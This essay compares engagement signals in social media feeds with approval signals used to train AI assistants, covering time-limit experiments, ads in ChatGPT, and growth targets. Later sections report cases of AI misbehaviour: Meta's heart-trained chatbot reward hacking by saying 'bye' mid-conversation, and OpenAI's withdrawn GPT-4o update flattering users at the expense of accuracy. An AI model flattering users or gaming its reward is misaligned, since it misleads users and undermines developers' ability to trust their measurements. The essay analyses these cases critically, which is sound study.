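People like and repost posts that fit their values, but they reply about as readily to posts that don't, presumably often to argue. Replies were only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but Epstein and colleagues note that the code X released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. They suspect a loop in which people argue with a post, the algorithm shows them more like it, and they argue again. They haven't tested this with an experiment, and their data on actions covers only 961 actions from 149 people.

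The measure of values is also indirect. Someone who cares deeply about protecting nature may still prefer jokes in her feed to posts about forests. Milli and colleagues asked about the tweets themselves, which is better for this purpose. Even so, the result about replies fits what happened at Facebook, where a heavy weight on comments favoured posts that drew angry comments.

### Time limits that people set for themselves

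Both audits depend on what people say, and economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, stated preferences may fail to predict what people do, and respondents may give the answers they think researchers want. Few people like to say in a survey that they enjoy angry political posts. Evidence that people act to limit their own use would be more convincing, especially if they gave something up to do it.

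*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment on about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers wanted to separate two causes of heavy use. One is habit formation, where using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow. The other is a self-control problem, where people use an app more today than they would have chosen in advance.

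One experiment measured habit by paying a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the unpaid group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. This lasting difference suggests that their earlier use had been partly habit.

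To measure self-control, they gave another random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit once they reached it. Limits were optional, but 78% of the group set ones that restricted their use and kept them in place through the final weeks of the experiment. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the tool.

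The limits make it hard to dismiss the whole gap as people giving the answer that sounds right, because someone doing only that would have little reason to pay for a tool that locks her out of Instagram, or to keep it for three months. The surveys did encourage participants to set limits that matched their stated ideal, though, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

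From these results, the researchers estimated how much people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems. The limits directly reduced use by 22 minutes a day. Habit adds to this effect because each extra minute today increases the desire to use the apps tomorrow. With habit included, the researchers estimated a long-run reduction of 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. That estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to a change in price, so the 22-minute figure is more reliable. The six apps include web browsers, which people use for much besides social media.

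Participants differed widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief based on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. A platform that reduced everyone's use by the average amount would cut too much for some users and far too little for others.

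People can overuse apps and still be better off with them. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across all American social media users. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Kleinberg and colleagues' formulas show how a user can lose from overuse and still benefit overall. Take someone who wants two items per session, each worth 2, with W = 1. If 31% of what she sees is unwanted, she sees 0.9 unwanted items, and her utility is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. She loses almost half of what the app could have given her but still gains from using it.

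### Whether people feel better with less

If people spend more time on these apps than they want to, one might expect them to feel much better when they stop. The measured effects are small:

| Change | Improvement in well-being, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Payment for using social media less | 0.09 |
| Self-chosen time limits | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Four weeks off Facebook (study published in 2020) | 0.09 |
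| Five additional weeks off Facebook or Instagram (study published in 2025) | about 0.05 |

An improvement of 0.05 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, and an improvement of 0.09 would move them to about the 54th. Allcott and colleagues point out that 0.09 is still 25 to 40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as group training or self-help therapy. But in their own experiment the improvement came mostly from better concentration. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety didn't change significantly.

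These results count against the claim that social media makes the typical adult miserable. They provide less evidence about teenagers, or about the 13% of people with the most unwanted use. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that algorithms trained on quick reactions contribute to mental health problems, but acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes them. The associations between heavy use and poor mental health are more consistent than the causal evidence.

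The small effects also don't show that the gap between actual and endorsed use is unimportant. A woman who meant to read a novel but scrolled for an hour instead may be just as cheerful as if she had read it. She still didn't spend that hour as she wanted, and a general question about her happiness is a poor way to find that out.

Well-being is also too insensitive a measure for most product decisions. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations from removing the product altogether takes about 6,400 answers per group. Detecting a ranking change with a tenth of that effect would take about 640,000 per group.

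### Staying because everyone else does

Paying one person to leave Facebook doesn't show what her life would be like if her friends left too. Bursztyn and colleagues studied this difference in experiments with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They asked how much students would need to be paid to leave while others stayed, and how much it would be worth to them if they and other students left together. The platforms were worth a lot to their users by the first measure, but the second showed that many active users would have preferred a world without the platform.

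One person can give both answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student wants $50 to leave Instagram for a month while her friends stay, but would pay $20 for everyone at her college, including her, to leave. An analyst who asks only about leaving alone will conclude that Instagram gives her $50 of value a month. But much of that $50 compensates her for being the only one who misses party invitations, a disadvantage created by Instagram's popularity. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap.

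A more accurate record of her behaviour or a longer holdout wouldn't reveal the trap, because she keeps coming back for a good reason. Time limits wouldn't help either, since her problem isn't a lack of self-control. The result also means that estimates of a platform's value based on paying individuals to leave probably overstate what it adds to people's lives. However, the students were asked about everyone leaving, which they hadn't experienced, and students may depend on these apps more than other people do.

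People mostly use assistants alone, so this kind of trap should be weaker for assistants. It could still arise where people feel they have to use an assistant because their classmates or colleagues do.

### Whose preferences should count

One could object that it is paternalistic for a platform to show people less of what they click on and more of what they endorse. Adults who spend the evening watching people argue have made a choice, and an engineer who decides that their "real" self would prefer a documentary is replacing their judgment with her own. Kleinberg and colleagues' model has an answer built in, because it counts only the deliberating self's preferences, but nothing in the mathematics justifies doing so. Someone who plans to watch lectures and then laughs at a silly film for two hours may have been wrong about what she would enjoy.

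Reflection is fallible, but that objection doesn't favour ranking by engagement. A feed has to put something first, and a company that ranks by clicks has also chosen which of a person's conflicting preferences to serve. Companies usually choose clicks because they are plentiful. Ranking by behaviour would be neutral only if people endorsed their own behaviour, and most participants in the time-limit experiment chose to restrict theirs.

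The objection is much stronger against some measures than others. A time limit a person sets for herself serves a preference she has expressed, and she can remove it the next day. The same goes for a feed that uses her own answers about which posts she wants. A cap the company imposes on everyone would also restrict the 42% who were content with their phone use. Allcott and colleagues favour tools that help people follow their own long-run preferences while leaving them as much freedom as possible. Where a company has to choose a default, it can at least ask a sample of users which version they would want, and let the rest switch.

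For an assistant, giving a person the honest check of her café plan that she asked for is different from deciding for her that she shouldn't open a café.

### How much engagement a platform has to give up

Companies may worry that optimizing for what users value will reduce engagement. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) argues that the loss can be close to zero. In its model, people have no self-control problems and always pick the option they value most, but the platform records only whether they picked something, not how much they valued it.

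On each visit, the platform shows two items, and the person takes one of them or neither. Popular items have a value of 1 for everyone, plus random variation between items. Niche items have a value of −1 for most people, but a small share of users, p, value them at (1 − p)/p. (This p is unrelated to moreishness.) If p is 1%, one person in a hundred values niche items at 99. The average value of niche items across all users is zero, so a system that ranks by average appeal always shows two popular items and never identifies the users who love niche ones.

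Besbes and colleagues compare this policy with one that starts by showing one item of each kind. If a person's choices suggest she isn't an enthusiast, the platform switches to two popular items. The effect depends on the discount factor, which is the weight the platform gives to future visits. At 0, only the current visit counts, and near 1, the next visit counts almost as much.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
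|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

These numbers follow from the standard formulas for choices with random variation. With two popular items, the probability that a person picks one of them is 2e/(1 + 2e), or 84.5%. For someone who dislikes niche items, replacing one popular item with a niche one lowers the probability of picking either item to 75.5%, which is the 10.6% relative loss in the first row. The loss lasts only until the platform has learned her taste, so it matters less the more future visits count.

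Nearly all of the 53% gain in utility goes to the enthusiasts. Under the popular policy, an average visit is worth ln(1 + 2e), or about 1.86. Enthusiasts add about p × (1 − p)/p, which is close to 1 when p is small, and 1/1.86 is about 54%. The gain stays large however rare the enthusiasts are, because the model assumes that rarer tastes are proportionally more intense. With p at 1%, one person in a hundred gets an enormous benefit, and the other 99 get slightly less than before while the platform learns about them. Besbes and colleagues also simulated other distributions of taste, in which the platform doesn't know the values in advance, and again found large gains in utility for a very small loss of engagement. But the 53% figure depends on the model's assumptions, and a real platform shouldn't expect to match it.

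Engagement hardly distinguishes a video someone quite likes from one that starts a lifelong hobby, since people click on both. A platform can therefore risk showing unusual items alongside safe ones. An assistant has less room to do this when it gives a single answer instead of offering both a safe one and an adventurous one.

The result doesn't cover content that people regret. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, switching from the more moreish content back to the original content shortens the average session by 36%, from 3.5 items to 2.25, and exploration can't change that. Whether the platform loses anything overall depends on which users had stopped coming. With the two groups described earlier, the users with better alternatives return, and the average across everyone rises from 1.75 items to 2.25.

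There is some evidence that real platforms can make this kind of change with little loss of engagement. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues moved posts with a lot of political hostility further down people's feeds on X. People liked and shared posts as much as before.

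## How approving an answer differs from engaging with a feed

An assistant's developers use different signals than a feed's engineers do, though most of these signals have a close equivalent in a feed.

| Signal from an assistant's user | Nearest equivalent in a feed | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down on an answer | Like or "not interested" | Only the developer sees it |
| Heart on an answer | Heart or "love" reaction to a post | It marks text that the product itself wrote |
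| Choice between two answers to one question | Click on one of several items | She can read both before choosing |
| Occasional prompt to rate an answer | Item-level survey | She may not have acted on the answer yet |
| Another message in the same conversation | More watch time | It can mean interest or a failed answer |
| Return visit | Days active in a month | Her next request may show why she came back |
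| New or renewed subscription | Membership of a paid service such as Netflix | Most feeds are free and have no such signal |

A like on Facebook is partly a message to the friend who posted the photo. A thumbs up on an answer goes only to the developer, so users have no social reason to press it, and it probably reflects their judgment more accurately than a like does. When a user chooses between two answers, she judges both on the same question at the same moment, so neither her mood nor the difficulty of the question can explain her preference. But the choice is only relative, so if both answers praise a weak café plan, the developer learns only which kind of praise she prefers.

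### Composing instead of selecting

A feed can promote only what someone has already posted, while an assistant can write a new answer for each user. Even a badly weighted ranking formula can't show a woman a YouTube video predicting that her café will succeed if nobody has made one. An assistant can write that prediction in a second and mention the café by name.

Feeds filled up with material made to score well, but only after publishers noticed what worked and changed how they wrote. Training an assistant both identifies which answers win approval and makes the assistant more likely to give them, so a habit of flattery can spread across many subjects before anyone outside the company sees it. This is the main reason approval is riskier as a training target for an assistant than as a ranking signal for a feed.

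The developer of an AI assistant can at least undo the damage faster than a feed's operator can. Facebook could change its ranking weights, but publishers would still know that outrage drew engagement. OpenAI decided within two days to withdraw an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

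### When a good answer ends the conversation

Watch time is a biased measure, but longer viewing is usually a better sign, since someone who leaves a video after four seconds probably didn't want it. With an assistant, it is unclear whether more time is a good or bad sign. Someone who closes the app after forty seconds may have got the spreadsheet formula they asked for, or may have seen that the answer was useless and given up.

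Developers acknowledge that more time with an assistant doesn't always mean it was more useful. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Anthropic wrote in *Claude is a space to think* that the most useful interaction might be a short one. Time in the app is an even weaker measure of usefulness when an assistant books a doctor's appointment while the user does something else.

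Because time spent in a conversation is so ambiguous, assistant developers need approval ratings more than feed developers do, but they also have less to check them against. A feed's engineers can spot a video that collects likes from people who barely watch it, but a short conversation doesn't give an assistant's developers the same reason to doubt a thumbs up. Satisfied users may also be less likely to leave a rating, because someone who got the formula she needed has already left, while someone on his fourth failed attempt is still there and annoyed enough to press a button.

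### Approving what one cannot check

A viewer knows better than anyone else whether a comedy amused her. But when she asks an assistant to explain her lab results, one of OpenAI's own examples of a helpful use, she is poorly placed to judge whether the explanation is correct, and she might not have needed to ask if she could check it herself.

Suppose two assistants each answer 100 tax questions. The careful one gets 80 right, and the confident one gets 70 right. Users never approve of an answer if they spot an error in it. When they don't spot one, they approve of 60% of the careful assistant's answers and 65% of the confident assistant's, because the confident assistant sounds surer.

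| | Careful assistant | Confident assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 | 30 |
| Approvals if users spot every error | 80 × 60% = 48 | 70 × 65% = 45.5 |
| Approvals if users spot one error in ten | 98 × 60% = 58.8 | 97 × 65% = 63.1 |

When users miss most errors, ratings favour the assistant that makes 50% more of them. Collecting more ratings would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Feeds have this problem too, so YouTube lets the judgments of trained evaluators override user satisfaction on news and science. The problem is more serious for assistants because so many users ask questions they can't answer themselves.

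Timing adds to the risk. Someone who rates a video she has just finished has already had most of what it will give her, but someone who rates advice about a difficult talk with her boss as soon as she reads it hasn't had the talk yet. Her rating therefore measures how good the advice sounded, and the developer may never learn how the talk went.

### Whose ratings shape the answers

On both feeds and AI assistants, button feedback comes only from users who choose to give it. The consequences of this self-selection differ because a feed ranks separately for each person, whereas developers usually train one assistant model for everyone.

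An assistant might have 100 users, of whom 20 approve of lavish praise 90% of the time and leave ten ratings each a month. The other 80 approve of it only 30% of the time and leave one rating each. Praise then gets 180 + 24 = 204 approvals from 280 ratings, or 73%, although the average approval rate across users is only 42%. A feed could learn from the 80 users' own behaviour to show them less praise, but a single model trained on the pooled ratings would praise all 100.

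A shared model is easier for outsiders to test, though. A researcher who gives ChatGPT a weak café plan gets roughly the answer many other users would get. Milli and colleagues needed 806 volunteers and a browser extension to find out what Twitter was showing people.

Memory, an assistant's store of details from earlier conversations, makes the product personal again. OpenAI's "dots" are always-on agents that act without waiting for a request. The employee who leads the work on them told reporters that his dot had learned which playgrounds suit his two-year-old and now suggests a family outing every Sunday, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*. If training has led a model to give answers that win approval, it could use such details to give the kind of praise that works on a particular person. A researcher using a new account would not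 see this, because the account has no stored details.

Memory can also make approval less important. The woman with the café plan can tell her assistant once that she wants blunt criticism of her numbers, and it can apply that instruction to every later plan. She has stated a reflective preference in her own words, which she couldn't do with a "see less" button. Whether memory helps or harms her depends on whether the assistant gives more weight to that instruction or to her pleased reactions to praise.

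### Checks that do not depend on approval

Developers of assistants have one large advantage over developers of feeds, because they can test whether some answers are correct. When an assistant writes a program, they can run it against tests with known correct results. If users approve of code that fails, the developers find out the same day, and they can train on the test results as well as the ratings. They can also check the answer to an arithmetic problem, or whether a quotation appears in the cited document. Feed developers have no equivalent test for a comedy clip. Their quality scores help, but these mostly rest on somebody's judgment of what counts as clickbait or trash.

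Where these checks exist, they make approval much safer to use, though a program can pass an incomplete set of tests without solving the user's problem. The checks also cover some subjects better than others. A developer can check the sums in the café plan, but not whether the street needs another café. There is no reference answer for "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT should help the person think that question through rather than answer it. People probably want reassurance most on subjects like these, so good results on code are little evidence that approval is a safe guide to personal advice.

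### What companies earn from more use

A company that sells advertising in a feed makes money from another half hour of scrolling at little cost, whereas another hour with an assistant can be expensive to provide. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, equal to 55% of its revenue. That figure includes the development of new models, so answering users cost less than the total.

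Whether a company wants people to use its assistant more depends on how it earns money from them. In an invented example, each answer costs the company 1 cent. Metered customers pay 3 cents per answer. Ad-supported users pay nothing, but one answer in five carries an ad that earns the company 10 cents.

| Company's monthly profit on one user | 300 answers | 600 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free, no ads | −$3 | −$6 |
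| Free, with ads | +$3 | +$6 |
| $20 subscription | +$17 | +$14 |
| Metered | +$6 | +$12 |

OpenAI argued in its 2025 statement that its goals match its users', because people will keep subscribing if ChatGPT genuinely helps them. The table partly supports this, since the company gains when a subscriber renews and loses a little when she spends longer using ChatGPT. However, people may also renew because they are attached to an assistant that flatters them. And most users don't subscribe. Mediasat's *OpenAI повідомила про понад 100 млн платних користувачів ChatGPT* (December 2026) reported over 100 million paying users out of more than 1.2 billion a week, or about one in twelve.

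Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads, partly because ads would reward the company for increasing how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. But Anthropic also earns more when customers use Claude more, since usage fees brought in $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026). Customers are a better safeguard against this incentive than against the one from ads, because a business that pays for each coding job can see both the bill and whether the code works, and many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage at short notice.

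### Advertising at the end of 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, it had extended them to 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Only the Free and cheaper Go plans carry ads, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. In August, ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, while a Plus subscriber pays $240. Ads had not yet reached every country, so the gap will probably narrow.

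Google also shows ads in AI Mode, its conversational search. In October 2026, it announced ads in AI Mode for ten more countries and sponsored results during follow-up questions in the United States (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Google may also add ads to its assistant, Gemini. TecnoAndroid's *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* describes a Google job listing for someone to design ads based on Gemini conversations, though Google has given no launch date.

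OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would not influence answers and stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* explains how the first promise works in practice. A separate language model summarises the conversation, retrieves possible ads and judges whether they would be useful to the user before considering advertisers' bids. If the user has allowed personalised ads, the model can also use their earlier chats.

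This separation should stop a shoe company from buying a recommendation inside an answer, but it doesn't remove the incentive to get people to ask more questions. Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged the promise about time spent the harder one to keep, and newer ad formats add to that doubt. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a prompt. Each further message can therefore create another place for an ad. The promise covers time spent but not the number of messages or days of use, so a company could raise those without breaking it.

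OpenAI's early evidence about how users react to ads in ChatGPT is limited. In a 26 March update to *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026), about six weeks after the test began, OpenAI reported that the ads had no impact on its measures of trust and that users dismissed few of them, but it gave no figures. Google's research on search ads found that people's reactions kept changing for months, so six weeks is too short to show the lasting effect. People who dislike the ads may also put up with them, because free users who opt out get fewer messages a day.

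Anthropic's promise isn't permanent either, since the company says only that it will explain its reasons if it has to revisit the decision. It is now publicly listed, and Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas* quotes advertising consultants who expect it to change its mind. Other companies have changed their minds about ads. Netflix resisted them for years before introducing them in 2022, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called them a "last resort" in 2024.

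### Two readings of a return visit

Companies compete for users even without advertising. On 4 August 2025, OpenAI said that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said that it tracks whether they come back each day, week or month, and takes those visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

Two months later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He wrote that OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman followed with a "code red" that called for more personalisation and delayed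 the company's work on ads, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*. Keeping users apparently mattered more to OpenAI then than starting to earn money from ads.

The goal is consistent with the statement, which lists daily returns among the things OpenAI watches. It also doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models to bring people back, because a company-wide target is several steps away from a training reward. But setting a deadline for raising a number goes further than watching it, because the deadline gives every team a reason to favour changes that increase the number.

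OpenAI's interpretation of return visits has much to support it. Few people stay with an assistant because their friends are there, and they can easily try a rival, so someone who keeps getting bad answers has good reason to leave. Return visits over a long period can also reveal that a product impresses people for a week and then disappoints them, as Facebook's two-year clickbait experiment did.

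On the other reading, AI developers are mistaking habit for endorsement, as feed developers did. The best evidence is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. In A/B tests before its release, users both preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Frequent use is therefore no proof of benefit, though the finding doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed these users, since lonely people may simply use it more.

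The second reading is more convincing for *daily* returns, because many useful tasks don't come up every day. Someone who asks about her taxes in April and a lease in September may be very well served but adds almost nothing to the count of daily users. Someone who wants company or reassurance can come back every evening.

A daily-user target doesn't separate growth in usefulness from growth in habit. Suppose 1,000 people each use an assistant three days a week, which makes about 429 users on an average day. Raising that by 5%, to 450, could mean attracting 50 new people with the same pattern of use, or getting the original 1,000 to open the app 3.15 days a week. Proactive agents make it easier to get existing users to visit more often. When a dot notices a change in someone's calendar and messages her about it, her visit may be as weak a sign of value as one that follows a Facebook notification.

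Developers can learn more from a return visit to an assistant than from a return visit to a feed, because the assistant's user usually types what she wants. She may bring a new task after the last one went well, or the same broken spreadsheet for the third day in a row. Both count as retention, but only the first suggests that the assistant helped.

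## Training an assistant on likes, thumbs and preferred answers

Companies can train an assistant on users' approval, and they can also use that approval to decide which finished version to release. The best-documented attempt at training on approval comes from Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained its Meta AI chatbot to get more heart reactions and then tested it on real users.

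### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta AI users can press and hold an answer to leave a heart on it, and they do this for about one answer in a thousand. Developers usually train on comparisons by paid annotators who follow written guidelines, but Han and colleagues wanted a signal from ordinary users, whose priorities may differ from the annotators'. A heart is clearly positive, and Meta AI has so many conversations that even this low rate gives plenty of data. The researchers also checked whether feedback on a user's first day predicted that the user would still be active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts sent that day.

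| First-day feedback | Change in the odds of returning |
|---|---|
| Heart rate 10 percentage points higher | +8% |
| Thumbs-up rate 10 points higher | +5% |
| Thumbs-down rate 10 points higher | −7% |

The links are in the expected direction, but they are weak grounds for choosing a training target. As in a feed's logs, keen users probably give more hearts and return more often, whatever the chatbot writes. The links are also small. A 10-point rise in the heart rate, which is a hundred times the average rate, goes with 8% higher odds of returning. For a new user with a 30% chance of returning, that would raise the chance to about 31.6%. Meta's most successful version raised the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts did cause people to return, the same regression implies that this increase would raise the odds by only about 0.02%. Hearts could therefore rise a great deal without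 any detectable change in retention. The paper gives no retention figures for the live test.

### Predicting hearts

The team trained a reward model on a million answers, 100,000 of which had hearts. The model estimates the probability of a heart from the answer and up to ten preceding turns of the conversation, with an AUC of 0.85. Hearts are single ratings rather than choices between paired answers. In a trial on a public dataset, splitting pairs into single ratings lowered a reward model's accuracy by only about 3%, so single ratings are usable.

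A bigger problem is that every answer without a heart counts as a negative example, even an excellent one that the user acted on. People also seldom give refusals a heart, so the reward model tends to score justified refusals low. Filtering out such examples barely helped. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style.

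It was very good at forecasting hearts, though. The researchers used it to score answers to the same 10,000 prompts from ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained for hearts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rate in live A/B tests. Ten versions is a small sample, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be useful. A company could estimate in an afternoon how many hearts a new version would get.

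The correlation shows that one can predict hearts. It doesn't support Han and colleagues' conclusion that hearts are "a solid proxy for user satisfaction", because even a perfect prediction of hearts is no better a guide to satisfaction than hearts themselves.

### Three versions of the same chatbot

The team had the assistant write four answers to each prompt, then trained it towards the highest-scoring one, with the usual penalty for drift. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety, with weights fixed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

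| | Hearts weight 0 | Hearts weight 0.1 | Hearts weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

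The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because scores of this kind have no natural zero. The gaps in average score were 0.07 and 0.25 points. If the rule for paired comparisons given earlier applies to these averages, annotators would prefer the answer from the version without hearts about 52% of the time against the moderate version and about 56% of the time against the aggressive one. So by the annotators' standard, the moderate version was only slightly less helpful, while the aggressive one was noticeably less helpful.

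Whether 28% more hearts is worth that depends on what the hearts represent. Per million answers, the aggressive version gained 280 hearts, while about 21,000 more answers contained "bye". The extra hearts may mean that many people who never press the button were also happier, or they may equally come from a small group who like warm farewells. The heart count alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

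The 28% is well beyond chance. The 9.7% is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%. Han and colleagues calculated the interval as if every prompt were independent, but one person sends many prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The gains were greatest in role play, relationship support and companionship, where hearts had already been most common. The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed, so the assistant hadn't simply learned to write more.

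### Why the chatbot learned to say goodbye

The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said "Bye!" and wished the person well each time. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without delivering what the score was meant to represent.

The cause was a pattern in the training data. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation that has gone well, and such conversations tend to end with a farewell. Answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to have a heart. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if no one gives a heart because of the word itself.

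| | Last answer of a good conversation | All other answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Hearts | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Answers with "bye" | 3,000 | 4,500 | 7,500 |
| Hearts on answers with "bye" | 12 | 3 | 15 |

Within each of the first two columns, answers with "bye" get hearts at the same rate as answers without it. But across the whole million answers, 0.2% of those with "bye" have a heart, compared with 0.1% overall. A reward model that picks up the overall pattern will score farewells higher. Training will then produce more of them, including in the middle of conversations, because it is easier for the assistant to say "bye" than to produce a good conversation.

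The reward model had the earlier turns as input, so it could have learned that a farewell belongs only at the end. It evidently didn't learn this well enough, since one high-scoring answer in the paper responds to a greeting by saying how nice it was to chat.

That answer came from the moderate version, which the paper lists as free of visible reward hacking because it didn't repeat its farewells. Yet the share of its answers containing "bye" had nearly tripled, and about three-fifths of the total increase had occurred by a weight of 0.1. A team that looks only for absurd transcripts will notice the problem late.

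Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts pushed this assistant towards ending sessions, whereas watch time favours longer ones, and some users may well have preferred the shorter sessions. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented fewer unnecessary follow-up questions as an improvement when it released its GPT-5.5 Instant model in May 2026. To tell whether the drop in this assistant's questions is an improvement or a side effect of training on hearts, someone has to read the conversations and judge whether the user still needed something, which a count of the questions can't show.

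### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT's default model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, which cover things like whether answers are correct, safe, helpful and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

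Adding a signal can weaken an existing one, even if nobody changes the existing one. Two possible answers to the woman with the café plan, again with invented scores, show how.

| | Honest review | Flattering review |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs signal | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total with primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Total with 60% primary, 40% thumbs | 0.64 | 0.66 |

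The primary signal favours the honest review as strongly as before, but it no longer decides the outcome. In this example, the flattering review wins once the weight on thumbs passes 37.5%, so a small increase near that point can change the assistant's behaviour abruptly.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each of the changes, not only the use of thumbs, may have contributed once they were combined, although each had looked beneficial separately. That is quite possible. Suppose an honest answer leads a flattering one by 10 points, and each of three changes cuts the lead by 4. Any one change would leave the honest answer 6 points ahead, but all three together would put the flattering answer 2 points ahead, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem. OpenAI's post doesn't describe a test that removed the changes one at a time, so the share due to thumbs remains unknown.

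Before launch, OpenAI's standard tests showed no problem, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to check their impression. The company launched the version based on the users' positive signals and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

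Days earlier, in a shorter post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The post also describes thumbs as one of the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models, so the April change was probably not the first use of thumbs.

### The version called HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe how OpenAI chose this version. Engineers trained many candidates with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. When they tested these on users, the clear winner was one that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily.

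The reporters' sources also disagree with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its post suggests.

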